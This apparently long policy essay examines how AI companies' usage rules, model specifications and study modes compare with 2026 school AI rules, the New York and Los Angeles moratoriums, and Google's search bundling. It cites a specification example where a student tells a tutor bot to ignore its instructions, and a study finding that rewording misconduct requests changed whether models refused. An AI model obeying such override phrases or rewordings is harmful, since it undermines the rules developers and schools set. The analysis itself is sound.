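Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited an earlier version of its rules to output that reaches consumers, so a university that ranked applicants and showed the rankings only to its staff might not have been covered. The current version applies to anyone who uses the products for such recommendations. Anthropic waives human review for a few favorable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for admitting an applicant.

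OpenAI's rule is shorter. It forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" and names education as one of those areas, but doesn't specify whether an ordinary course grade is high-stakes. OpenAI's terms for teacher accounts give "learning assessment" as an example of proper use, which a teacher could easily take to include grading. OpenAI also bans inferring people's emotions in schools, with the same medical and safety exceptions as the EU AI Act.

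Google requires human supervision when automated decisions could seriously harm someone's rights in a high-risk domain. Its examples include employment, housing and insurance. Education is not listed, but the examples are illustrative, so admissions could qualify.

On grading, the companies are closer to Washington, D.C.'s yellow category than to New York's red one. They require a person to review the most serious decisions, and none objects to AI suggesting a grade.

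### Younger users

Schools that limit AI by age worry mostly about learning, while the companies' rules for minors mostly concern harmful content. OpenAI's policy forbids exposing minors to graphic violence or promoting unhealthy diets to them. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* describes extra content filters for teenagers and an infinite scroll setting that is off by default. These protections don't stop a 14-year-old from having AI write a book report.

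The companies also set different minimum ages. Since 2023, OpenAI's consumer terms have allowed users as young as 13 with a parent's permission. Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be at least 18, according to the constitution it published in January 2026, though other organizations can build products for minors on its models.

Google has gradually lowered its age limits. In March 2023, its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* required users to be 18. That November, Google opened its chatbot, Gemini, to teenagers with personal accounts. THE Journal's *Google Brings Gemini AI to Teens in the Classroom* (2024) reports that American students aged 13 and over could then use it through school accounts, if their administrators enabled it. Google later opened the Gemini app to school accounts of all ages, according to LHRIC's *Google Workspace for K-12*, a page for schools.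 On August 10, 2026, less than a month before New York announced its moratorium, Google (2026) began extending Gemini in Google Classroom, its platform for assignments and class materials, to students of all ages.

### Disclosure and enforcement

Anthropic's disclosure rules mainly bind organizations. A college must tell applicants if AI helped rank them, and a company that runs a public chatbot on Claude must tell users they are talking to AI. OpenAI's usage policy has no equivalent rules. A separate OpenAI guide advises people to disclose AI use when their employer or school requires it, according to TokenFeed's *OpenAI publishes AI safety basics and the bar is pretty low*.

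The companies can do little to enforce their rules on cheating, because the cheating happens outside their products. OpenAI may see a request for an essay on *Macbeth*, but it doesn't see a student hand the essay in. Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's provides for reporting suspected cheating to a school. Both companies can suspend accounts, which is a mild penalty for a student who can switch to another chatbot.

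Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, describes automated systems and human reviewers that look for signs of misuse, such as attempts to generate dangerous or illegal content. When a student asks for an essay in order to cheat, the request looks like millions of innocent ones. Companies probably rarely act against ordinary homework cheating, so in practice these clauses mostly put the responsibility on the student.

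### How the models are supposed to behave

Usage policies set rules for customers, while OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies want their models to behave, which matters more to a student who has never read a usage policy.

The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. In one of its examples, a developer has set up a tutor for ninth graders that gives hints instead of solutions. When a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the model is supposed to keep giving hints because the developer asked for a tutor. A student who takes the same problem to ordinary ChatGPT faces no such developer restriction.

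Anthropic's constitution treats relying on Claude as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. Claude should act differently if the person has said they want to get better at coding, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the reliance isn't in their interest.

This test can lead to a different answer than a school would give. A 16-year-old who hates algebra might think it over carefully and still be glad to have Claude do it. Schools make algebra compulsory partly because they don't trust students to decide whether to learn it.

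In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for under-18s to the Model Spec, which say that its models should put teenagers' safety first and encourage them to seek support from people offline. Under the constitution, Claude should adapt its answers if there are signs that it is talking to a minor, but should not guess someone's age from weak evidence. OpenAI's additions on dependence are mainly about users who rely on a chatbot emotionally or withdraw from other people. Teachers worry about that too, but their rules are more often about students who can no longer write a paragraph alone.

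### Study modes

All three companies have added modes that coach students instead of answering for them. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities in April 2025, OpenAI released study mode for ChatGPT that July, and Google followed with Guided Learning in August. The modes work in similar ways. A student who enters a physics problem gets a question about which forces are acting, then a hint, then a check on whether they understand. Google's *AI and learning* describes Guided Learning as helping people "unearth the answer instead of just giving it away".

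The Turkish mathematics trial gives some support for withholding answers in this way. But students can usually leave a study mode whenever they like, and those most tempted to leave are probably the ones who most need the practice.

Tests by Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group, suggest that this is a real weakness. *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* (Torney) reports that in the group's January 2026 evaluation of Gemini for schools, Guided Learning was easy to switch out of, and Gemini would write full essays when asked. It also treated sixth graders and high school seniors the same. *Google promises to stop doing students’ homework for them* (Meltzer, 2026) says the reviewers did think the original Guided Learning showed promise.

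Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) tested the search engine's two main AI features: AI Overview, a summary above the ordinary results, and AI Mode, which works like a chatbot. Researchers entered 180 homework prompts across the two features, including math problem sets and humanities essays. AI Mode completed every assignment they gave it. The researchers used accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old, and found no meaningful difference between the accounts in the tests as a whole.

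The test used family accounts rather than school accounts and ended on July 1, 2026, before Google announced changes to search for students. Common Sense Media's testing institute also takes money from AI companies, including some whose products it reviews, though it keeps editorial control. The test is good evidence that AI Mode did homework by default, but it doesn't show what AI Mode would have done if the student had said the teacher banned AI.

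*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) found that models sometimes help with requests that they identify as violations of research integrity when asked directly. Rewording a request could change whether they refused. They refused more often when their system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, encouraged them to consider research norms first. A school that runs its own chatbot could similarly instruct it to consider the school's AI policy first. The results may not carry over, since students are not scientists and fabricating data is more obviously wrong than asking for help with an essay.

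### The same request in two classes

Suppose a student asks AI to write a 150-word description of a reusable water bottle for an online shop. In a web design class, the student may just need text for a shop page they are building, and the teacher is grading the layout and doesn't care who wrote the words. In a marketing class where the assignment is to write the description, the same request has AI do the whole task.

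The company sees the same sentence both times, and someone who sells water bottles could also have sent it. Suppose one sender in twenty is a student whose teacher forbids AI help. Refusing everyone would turn away nineteen legitimate users to stop that one student, who could quickly get the text elsewhere. Asking "Is this for school?" would help only when students answered honestly.

A school rule avoids this problem because the teacher knows what the task is for, but safety tests for AI models often can't avoid it. *EduZone* (2026), a framework for testing how safe models are for schools, counts a request for help during an exam as cheating only if the student "explicitly indicates an intent to gain an unfair advantage", so the same request wouldn't count if the student didn't mention that intent. Its ghostwriting category includes requests for "fully submit-ready work", which could also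 include the web design student's request.

A chatbot can do better if it knows the assignment. *Tutor, Not Solver* (2026) describes PeteChat, a university tutor whose designers heard from teaching assistants that homework scores had risen above 95% while exam performance fell. When a question resembles an item on a current assignment, PeteChat withholds the full solution, gives hints that follow the instructor's method, and reminds the student of the course's policy. In the example, the marketing instructor could list the description as an assignment and the web design instructor could leave it out. Students can still open ChatGPT in another tab, but PeteChat shows that whether a chatbot knows the assignment depends partly on how it is designed.

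Google has less excuse for this ignorance than OpenAI or Anthropic, at least inside its own classroom software. According to Torney, Google told The New York Times that students would be able to ask Gemini about assignments their teachers had provided. Gemini could therefore have access to the assignment, but it would still need the teacher's AI rule, which the teacher could set with a menu beside the due date.

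### Who should draw the line?

The best argument for letting schools set the limits on AI use is that they disagree about what those limits should be. If a company banned AI outlines to satisfy Berkeley's law school, it would make assignments unworkable for every teacher who uses Level 2 of the AI Assessment Scale, which allows them. Districts leave most of these decisions to teachers for the same reason, and a company knows much less about a class than the district does. OpenAI describes its rules as "no substitute" for legal requirements, professional duties and ethical obligations. Anthropic's terms for schools make the customer responsible for judging whether the output suits its use and where a person should review it.

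This argument isn't strong, because students can use the software from the day it appears, before their school has decided anything, and the company has already chosen how it behaves by default. Kevin McKee, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Meltzer that the company trains models by default to be assistants that "can do the work for the user", while students need to do the work themselves. A teacher who wants the software to give hints instead of answers therefore has to change the default.

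In August 2026, Google switched Gemini on by default in Google Classroom for many students under 18. The change applied only to schools that had already given students access to Gemini or a related Google tool, but several administrators learned of it only afterwards. Torney objects that this approach "defaults to adoption, rather than permission".

A chatbot inside the school's own software looks as if the school has approved it, and a student could reasonably take its presence as permission. One educator in Education Week's *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026) doubts that the default matters much, since nearly all his students already have the tool on their phones. Unlike Google, Microsoft and OpenAI aim their education platforms more at teachers and limit student use, Meltzer reports.

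### Google's search requirement

On November 3, 2026, Google reversed the default. Chris Phillips, who runs its education business, announced the change in a company blog post, *Designing responsible AI for learning* (2026). Gemini, Gemini in Classroom, Gemini Notebook and Google Search will be "entirely off" for school students until administrators turn them on, according to passages Barry Schwartz quotes in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (2026). Google presents this as giving schools control.

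Schools can't turn on search without its AI features. ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that the post doesn't state this explicitly. Phillips told reporters in a briefing that a school that "simply wants AI off" can choose "to not have Search on at all". Google later clarified that schools can keep search and turn off Gemini and Gemini Notebook, but AI Overview and AI Mode will stay in search. LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026) gives January as the start date.

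Schools must accept some AI to keep Google Search, but they don't have to accept Gemini. Their choice was much the same before the announcement. Common Sense Media noted in July that a school could block Google entirely but had no setting for search without AI. The announcement mainly changes the default. If a school does nothing, its students will get neither search nor AI from January, whereas previously they got both.

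That is an improvement on the August default, because a school now has to opt in. But opting in covers both search and summaries, which many schools would decide on separately. A district might want students to find newspaper articles about a drought without also getting a finished summary of its causes. Eisha Buch of Common Sense Media calls this a "choice that isn't really a choice", since hardly any school will give up Google Search. In The Next Web, Amanda Bickerstaff of the consultancy AI for Education made the same point about blocking Google: "What are you going to say? That kids can't search the web?"

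Google is responding by making the AI in search act more like a tutor. When it detects that a student wants certain kinds of homework help, it will guide the student through the problem step by step. A student who asks for help writing a book report, for example, should get prompts to think it through. Google planned to start with a pilot in selected American schools in November. The change could remove much of the harm that Common Sense Media found. But Google, rather than the teacher, will decide what looks like homework and how much help is appropriate, and the water bottle request would still be hard to classify.

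Google also says it can't remove AI from search because the two are so deeply integrated. Some districts have found ways to hide the AI anyway. Fairfax County, Virginia, developed a plug-in that removes the summaries from students' results. Yu (2026) reported in *How will LAUSD respond to Google’s AI mandate* that Los Angeles was still reviewing the announcement on November 9. A week later, the district had disabled AI Overview on school devices, probably with outside software. It called this a temporary suspension to keep students' experiences "age-appropriate and safe".

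Most schools object to the written answers and aren't asking Google to remove AI from the whole search engine. Google may be right about the engineering, since removing AI entirely is harder than hiding a summary. But two districts have removed the written answers from students' screens while keeping search, and Buch suggests that Google let every school do the same. A school that wanted the tutor could still turn it on, and districts without the money or staff to build a plug-in would have the same choice as Fairfax.

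## Why did New York and Los Angeles return to bans in 2026?

New York City and Los Angeles restricted students' AI use in September 2026 after parents organized against it. Many of those parents distrusted the school system and its software suppliers as much as they distrusted AI. Both districts had blocked ChatGPT soon after its release, then changed their minds within months.

### The first bans

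Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York blocked it on school devices and networks a month later. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed. By May 2023, New York's chancellor at the time, David Banks, was ready to "embrace" the chatbot's potential, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. That August, the Los Angeles superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said his district was looking into a more permissive policy.

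Los Angeles launched an AI-assisted learning platform, Ed, in March 2024, but cancelled its chatbot after three months, according to PBS's *Why Big Tech Is Offering Free AI to California Schools*. The city's later rules let students use AI from age 13, under supervision and after a lesson on digital citizenship. New York pledged to become a national leader in AI but had no firm citywide policy, so many schools wrote their own and many others avoided the subject. By spring 2026, children in Brooklyn were practicing pronunciation with an AI program and high school students in Queens were asking Google's Gemini how to improve their essays, according to The Star's *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story.

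A new ban was much harder to design than the first. In January 2023 a district could block one website, but by 2026 schools were using dozens of programs with AI built in, and New York's officials didn't know which ones.

### New York's draft and the backlash

Kamar Samuels, who became New York's schools chancellor in January 2026, later recalled that the school system's attitude at first was that "AI is here; we need to kind of figure it out". On March 24 the system released draft guidance built around the traffic-light scheme and gave the public 45 days to comment. An internal task force, a privacy working group and an advisory council that included industry leaders had spent a year on the draft, according to New York City Public Schools (2026).

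The draft mainly covered staff and left most student use to teachers' judgment. Hidalgo (2026), of the civic technology group BetaNYC, writes in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* that the draft "restricted nothing". That exaggerates, because the draft banned AI grading and counseling, but it is nearly true of students' own use.

The city had received more than 6,000 comments by the May 8 deadline, 48% from educators and 42% from parents, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails*. These percentages don't measure how many commenters opposed AI. Parents sent about 2,500 comments in a system of roughly 900,000 students, or one for every 360 students, so the comments are better evidence of how strongly some parents felt than of what most parents wanted. Parents in general seem less hostile, since most parents in Pew's national survey were okay with chatbot help for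 schoolwork.

Outside the comment process, opponents rallied on April 16, and more than 3,000 people signed a petition for a two-year moratorium. Later that month, Samuels halted plans for an AI-focused high school in Manhattan just before an oversight panel was due to vote on it. The panel's chair, Gregory Faulkner, did not believe any of its 22 members would have voted in favor. Faulkner also objected to the school's selective admissions, so AI wasn't the only issue. The school had some support, since many students had applied.

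In May, Samuels admitted that "we missed the mark" with the draft. In June, 29 of the 51 members of the City Council told the mayor that the guidance did too little to involve parents and teachers or protect student data, according to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026). Officials then postponed the final version, partly because of what they called a "shifting national conversation".

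At a council hearing that month, officials struggled to say how many schools used AI products, or which ones. Schools make most purchases themselves, and the city doesn't always track them. In July Samuels asked principals to stop buying educational software until the rules were ready. Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026) quotes a Manhattan principal who had already planned the next year's budget and programs and wished the department had finished its guidance earlier.

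### The moratorium through eighth grade

On September 2, Samuels and Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium on students' own use of generative AI from 2-K, the city's program for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. It covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the system.

High school students may use AI in career programs, under a teacher's supervision, or in one of five pilots: Quill, Edia, Brisk Teaching, Playlab and Intel AI-Ready Schools. New York City Public Schools expects students to use most of these tools for between 15 minutes (Quill) and 45 minutes (Playlab) a week, and Intel's program for one class period a week. Each student may join only one pilot. Hidalgo reports a cap of 50,000 students and five classes per school.

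Mamdani said none of the pilots was a chatbot. But the city's selection criteria included software that teaches teachers to build their own AI tools for students, and some of those tools could work much like chatbots.

Every high school student must also complete two 45-minute lessons on AI. The policy describes no such lessons for younger students, even though a seventh grader may well use a chatbot at home.

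The moratorium does not apply to assistive technology in a student's special education plan, or in a 504 plan, which supports students with disabilities who are not in special education. The team responsible for the plan decides what the student needs. Students with disabilities and students learning English may also keep other tools they need to follow lessons or communicate.

The city promised to switch off AI features in school software, including the reading tutor Amira and products from the publisher HMH. But eight days before classes began, officials had not published a list of affected programs, according to Chalkbeat's *What to know about NYC’s new AI ban and screen time limits* (2026). When a reporter asked whether students who broke the rule would be punished, Mamdani said only that implementation would begin with principals, superintendents and teachers.

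### The mayor's reasons

Mamdani compared AI to a stove, which suits a 16-year-old but not a 6-year-old. The comparison explains well why the city postponed AI instead of rejecting it, and why older students start with a teacher in the room. It is less helpful for deciding where to set the cutoff. Many 12-year-olds cook while a parent watches. If supervision makes a stove acceptable at that age, it might also make an AI math tutor acceptable, but the moratorium forbids AI tutors even when a teacher supervises.

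The dangers also differ, because children burn themselves on stoves by accident and have fewer accidents as they get older. A chatbot can harm a student's learning even when it works as intended, and a 16-year-old has at least as much homework to use it for as a younger child. The Turkish students who did worse on exams after practicing with an ordinary chatbot were in high school.

The mayor's argument about profit is a better reason to doubt evidence than to ban products. If the companies selling AI to schools often sponsor the favorable studies, as he said, a city can reasonably ask for independent evidence before it buys. But publishers of paper textbooks also want to make a profit, and so does Intel, whose program is among the five pilots. The argument also applies to every grade, so it can't explain why the moratorium stops at eighth.

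State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former middle school math teacher, compared AI to phones at the same event. He said New York State had more than a decade of research on the harms of smartphones and social media before it banned phones in schools, and he was glad the city wasn't waiting another decade. His argument doesn't depend on research about AI and young children, which barely exists. But it could justify pausing almost any new technology, so the value of this pause depends largely on what the city learns during it.

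The city may not learn much about the students it has restricted most, because all five pilots are in high schools and can't show whether AI helps or harms younger children. A Technology in Schools Coalition of students, parents, educators, union representatives and officials is due to recommend policies in April 2027, about seven months into the school year. When asked why he chose one year instead of the two that campaigners wanted, Mamdani said he wanted time to evaluate the results and would extend or amend the policy if necessary, but he did not specify what results would lead him to do either.

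### Los Angeles

The Los Angeles moratorium became public the same day, almost by accident, when district staff told the first meeting of a new school board committee on AI that students could no longer use generative AI on district devices. Senior administrators had imposed the block on their own authority, according to Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*. They were acting in the spirit of the board's unanimous June vote to limit screen time.

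That vote followed an April resolution that called for limits by grade and no student devices through first grade (Langreo and Prothero, 2026, *Nation’s 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use*). According to Dale (2026), the June policy set no specific limits on AI and left AI recommendations to the new committee.

The committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, had thought the previous year's rules still applied. "Breaking news here in the committee," she said. Another member, Nick Melvoin, was uncomfortable that the decision "didn't really come from the board". Neither objected to the moratorium itself. Parents from Schools Beyond Screens had come to demand one, so they had to change their speeches at the podium. One began by asking the district to act, then corrected herself and thanked it.

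| | New York | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Who announced it | Mayor and chancellor | Senior administrators |
| What came before | A draft, 45 days of comments and a council hearing | A vote on screen time that set no AI limits |
| Students covered | Nearly 600,000, from 2-K through eighth grade | About 378,000, in all grades |
| High schools | Five pilots and career programs | No generative AI on district devices |
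| Teachers | May plan lessons with AI | May use AI on district devices |
| Review | Coalition report in April 2027 | Committee recommendations by the end of the school year |

Los Angeles enforces its moratorium with Lightspeed, filtering software that blocks any website or app it classifies as an AI tool. Students can still use ChatGPT for homework on their own laptops, unless they are signed in to their district profiles.

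### Campaigners, unions and critics

New York's AI Moratorium Coalition, made up of teacher, student and parent organizations, had wanted a two-year moratorium in every grade. It called the city's policy a "step in the right direction" but still objects to the high school pilots, the limited restrictions on staff and the lack of measures for judging AI tools. In Chicago, school board candidates signed a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

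Teachers' unions were divided. Michael Mulgrew, president of New York's United Federation of Teachers, spoke favorably of "common-sense guardrails" when the city released its March draft. Some members disagreed, and a caucus within the union joined the coalition. One of these members, the fourth-grade teacher Martina Meijer, wants tighter rules for high school students because people use chatbots as free therapy.

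Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, a national union, had long promoted AI for teachers. In May she called for a ban on students using AI in elementary schools. When a reporter asked Mamdani why the union was missing from his September announcement, he pointed to a statement of support from Weingarten.

Two former deputy chancellors disagree about what students stand to lose. Dan Weisberg argues that AI can find students who are far behind, identify where they need support and design lessons to help them catch up. Shael Polakow-Suransky described a Bronx class that used an AI tutor to convert fractions into decimals. Many students got the right answers, but few seemed to understand what they were doing, and the teacher was too busy fixing technical problems to help. One classroom is weak evidence about AI tutors in general. Much of what Weisberg wants AI to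 do is also teachers' work, and teachers are still allowed to plan lessons with AI.

Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* notes growing evidence on what happens when students use AI directly. The results so far don't settle the argument. Education experts and students had mixed reactions to the Los Angeles block, according to LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026).

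Other critics doubt that a ban can work. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, Klein (2026) reports that a ban would be very difficult because so many digital tools now include AI. Homework is an even bigger gap. New York State already bans phones during the school day, so students can't easily get around the moratorium in class, but a seventh grader can still have a chatbot write a book report at home. When a reporter told Samuels that students were using AI at home to cheat, he replied that the policy limits use in school and that the city would keep helping teachers deal with the rest.

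This objection is strong if the aim is to stop cheating, but much weaker if parents mainly object to software that the school requires, because a district can remove that software. City Council member Lincoln Restler said he had received dozens of complaints from parents whose children were learning to read by talking to an AI program.

### Who were parents angry with?

Samuels first thought families were afraid of AI. After hearing their feedback on the draft, he concluded that they were mostly angry, and that their anger came with "a lack of trust in institutions", in the city's security and in educational technology companies. This is an official's summary rather than an analysis of the comments, but he had little reason to exaggerate distrust of his own department.

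Other evidence supports his account. Restler said that the parents, teachers and principal had all opposed the AI reading program, and that a small faction within the Education Department had pushed it anyway. The council members' letter asked for a pause and also complained about consultation and data. Parents objected that they didn't know which applications their children used or what information these collected. Their complaint was reasonable, since the department didn't have a full list either.

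Still, better consultation and stricter contracts would not have satisfied everyone. Faulkner said that anything with "a hint of AI" met strong opposition, and many parents believed that chatbots do children's thinking for them. The parents in Los Angeles celebrated a moratorium that administrators had adopted without telling even the school board, so they apparently cared more about the result than the process.

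### The dispute with Google since September

Distrust of vendors grew in November, when Google announced that schools could not have its search engine without AI. Mamdani accused the company of using "monopoly power" to force AI into schools. Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*, reports that Gonez called the announcement a cynical attempt to hold districts "hostage" and said its timing was no coincidence. Google says it was responding to schools that wanted more control.

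New York would struggle to leave Google. The school system has 1.3 million Chromebooks, about 500,000 of them assigned to students, and teachers post assignments on Google Classroom. Gould (2026) reports in *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search* that the city had disabled Gemini and AI Mode on students' Chromebooks by November 6. But two months into the moratorium, AI Overview was still showing students AI-written answers above their search results, and the city was asking Google to turn it off.

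Los Angeles disabled AI Overview within three days after parents spoke at a committee meeting, again without a formal announcement. Schools Beyond Screens asked parents for videos of their children's laptop screens, saw that the summaries were gone, and got the district to confirm the change, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026).

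Gould also describes several ways New York could respond. Kelly Clancy, a parent in the campaign for a total ban, wants schools to wean themselves off Google and spend more on libraries. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, believes Google's move breaks antitrust law and expects investigations. Alex Bores, a State Assembly member, points out that the search engine DuckDuckGo lets people opt out of AI.

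Naveed Hasan, who sits on the panel that votes on school contracts, suggests clauses that would stop companies from changing software without permission after the city buys it. This is probably the most practical idea, because it would cover every vendor and wouldn't require the city to replace its computers. But it wouldn't do much about Google's immediate plans unless the city could renegotiate its existing contracts. The search change is due in January, before either district finishes its review.

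The two districts may also find it harder to lift their restrictions than they did in 2023. Mills Rodrigo expects organized opposition to any rollback, and the parents who won the moratoriums are still campaigning. The Los Angeles committee meets next on December 9.

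## What do school rules imply for the legitimacy of AI governance?

Schools' experience with AI rules supports giving the public more say in how everyday chatbots behave and leaving some of the rules to local institutions. It is much less useful for governing AI that could harm people far from the user. If a district gets its rule on AI-generated outlines wrong, some students learn less and the board can change the rule next year. But a company that wrongly lets a model explain how to make a virus more dangerous may cause harm that nobody can undo.

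### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists often divide legitimacy into input, throughput and output. Input legitimacy depends on who had a say in a rule, and output legitimacy on whether the rule works. Fritz Scharpf used these two in a 1999 book on the European Union, whose officials make many rules that voters never directly approved. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is open and fair and whether rule-makers have to account for themselves.

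Schmidt and Wood (2019) argue in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* that input (the public's say in a rule) and output (how well the rule works) may compensate for each other. Voters may accept a rule they had no part in if it works well, or one that works poorly if they approved it. A good process can't replace either input or output, but a bad one can damage both. If a school board holds six orderly hearings and then adopts a rule that parents opposed and that doesn't work, the hearings add little to its legitimacy.

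Parents in Los Angeles welcomed a moratorium imposed without a board vote, but they got the rule they wanted, so their approval is weak evidence that process hardly matters. The reaction of parents who wanted AI tutors would be a better test.

The table scores three kinds of rule-maker. The scores are rough judgments about typical cases.

| | Elected school board | Single teacher | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
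| Input | Medium: parents can vote and testify, but most students can't vote, and the text may come from a template | Weak: nobody elects the teacher, though students can object in class | Weak: users can leave and some people join consultations, but the company decides |
| Throughput | Strong, if the board debates and votes in public | Medium: students can ask for reasons, but one person writes and applies the rule | Weak to medium: the rules are public and users can appeal some penalties, but staff decide in private |
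| Output | Uncertain: boards seldom measure results | Strong for one class, but confusing for students with several teachers | Mixed: companies can test their models, but chatbots still do homework on request |

AI companies have less throughput legitimacy than their many publications might suggest. Schmidt and Wood describe accountability as giving information, discussing it, and facing possible sanctions for misconduct. A school board publishes its policy, hears parents at meetings and can lose the next election, so it meets all three conditions. AI companies mostly give information. Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution, and Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's own progress, with closing comments from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to protect its mission. Customers can leave and regulators can step in, but parents who dislike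 how Claude handles homework can't vote out the company's leaders.

Weak public input is less of a problem for a teacher than for a company. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, recall Scharpf's point that democracies already delegate many tasks, such as running central banks and prosecuting crimes. A public school teacher's authority is also delegated, by a public body that can overrule the teacher. No public body asked OpenAI or Anthropic to decide how a chatbot should treat millions of people.

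Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that good procedures can't fill this gap. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has an Oversight Board that reviews the company's decisions about posts, somewhat like a court. The board can make those decisions fairer, but it can't explain why Meta should have the power to make them.

### Do people obey rules that match their norms?

One argument for basing AI rules on folk norms is that people will then obey them without much policing:

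1. People obey a rule more readily if it fits what they already consider acceptable.
2. School AI rules show what people consider acceptable.
3. AI rules outside schools also depend on voluntary obedience.
4. Therefore, governments and AI companies should use school rules as a guide.

The research closest to premise 1 supports a slightly different claim, which concerns how a rule is made more than its content. Abiri cites the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people comply because they consider an authority and its procedures proper, and not only because the result benefits them. A student may think a ban on AI proofreading is silly and still obey it because the teacher explained the reasons and listened to objections.

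Students' behavior only partly supports the premise. The students Mehreen and colleagues interviewed mostly accepted the rule on errors, but many students in New Zealand used AI in ways they knew were wrong. Students who agree with a rule may still break it to save an evening's work.

Premise 2 is weaker, because so many rules come from templates, lawyers or the state. Whether Premise 3 holds depends on the rule. An employer who asks staff to report their AI use relies on their honesty as much as a teacher does. By contrast, a law requiring developers to test their most powerful models applies to a handful of companies, which a regulator can inspect.

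The argument therefore works best for rules on disclosure and personal use. Even there, asking people what they consider fair would be better than copying what their school board adopted. Tyler's findings also suggest that rule-makers should give reasons and hear complaints. For decisions with serious consequences, Abiri recommends a short, plain-language letter explaining the decision, along with a way to contest it. A school could do the same for every student it accuses of cheating with AI.

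### Do local rule-makers know more?

A second argument is that schools show the value of local knowledge:

1. Whether a use of AI is acceptable depends on the particular situation.
2. Local people know the situation better than a government or an AI company does.
3. A bad local rule does most of its harm locally.
4. Therefore, local institutions should make the rules.

Schools strongly support premise 1, since the same request can be harmless in one class and cheating in another. Many jobs are similar. A hospital might let AI draft appointment reminders but not letters about test results, and its staff know which letters patients tend to misunderstand.

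Premise 2 is only partly true. Teachers know what an essay is for, but they usually can't tell whether a chatbot stores what students type or how often a detector wrongly flags a student's work as AI-written. New York's officials did not even know which programs in their schools contained AI. The argument also leaves out that, under local decisions, students may have to remember a different rule for every class.

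Premise 3 holds for most homework but not for everything that happens in a school. If a student makes a fake nude image of a classmate, for example, it can spread far beyond the district. The premise is false for AI that could help someone attack a power grid, because one careless jurisdiction could endanger all the others.

The best conclusion is to divide AI governance between central and local institutions. A central body can check things that are the same everywhere, such as data security and dangerous capabilities, while teachers and employers decide which tasks people should do themselves. Local institutions also need software that lets them make these decisions, and Google's refusal to offer schools search without AI takes one of them away.

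### Should people share in making the rules that bind them?

The third argument is about fairness, so it could succeed even if participation made rules no more effective:

1. People bound by a rule should share in making it.
2. AI companies' rules for their models bind the public.
3. The public has a workable way to share in making those rules.
4. Therefore, companies or governments should let it do so.

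Premise 1 is a moral claim, so no survey can prove it. But the school evidence shows that most parents want a say, though they often don't get one. The premise is most plausible if people can share in decisions indirectly. Most citizens don't help set interest rates, but they elect the legislature that decides what the central bank may do.

The word "bind" in Premise 2 is loose, because someone who dislikes ChatGPT's rules can use another chatbot, whereas a student can't easily change schools. Switching gets harder as companies build AI into search engines and office software, and a job applicant can't opt out of a model that an employer uses to rank résumés. For these people, a company's decisions about how its model behaves are closer to a public rule than to an ordinary product choice.

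### What happened when AI companies asked the public?

Premise 3 is easier to test, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to bring public views into their models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had members of the public write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with democratic ways to decide what rules AI should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports what the teams learned.

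OpenAI later ran its own survey, which it describes in *Collective alignment* (2025). In *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues turned the participants' comments into a public dataset.

| Project | Participants | Method | What changed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 American adults | Proposing principles and voting on them | A research model trained on the principles had lower bias scores | Nobody measured how closely the model followed the principles |
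| Democratic inputs | Separate groups recruited by ten teams | Various kinds of debate, voting and interviews | No model directly; OpenAI formed a team to continue the work | Some online recruits were unusually optimistic about AI |
| Collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranking four chatbot responses to each prompt | OpenAI adopted some changes to its Model Spec | OpenAI chose the prompts and decided which changes to make |
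| CoVal | The same people | Writing and rating criteria for good responses | No model directly; researchers can use the criteria to compare models | The short version favors the participants' dominant views |

Collective Constitutional AI came closest to letting people write the rules. Its participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things." Participants could add their own statements after casting 30 votes, and they submitted 1,127. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They also dropped requests that training couldn't fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

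To avoid simple majority rule, the researchers sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. They then gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus:

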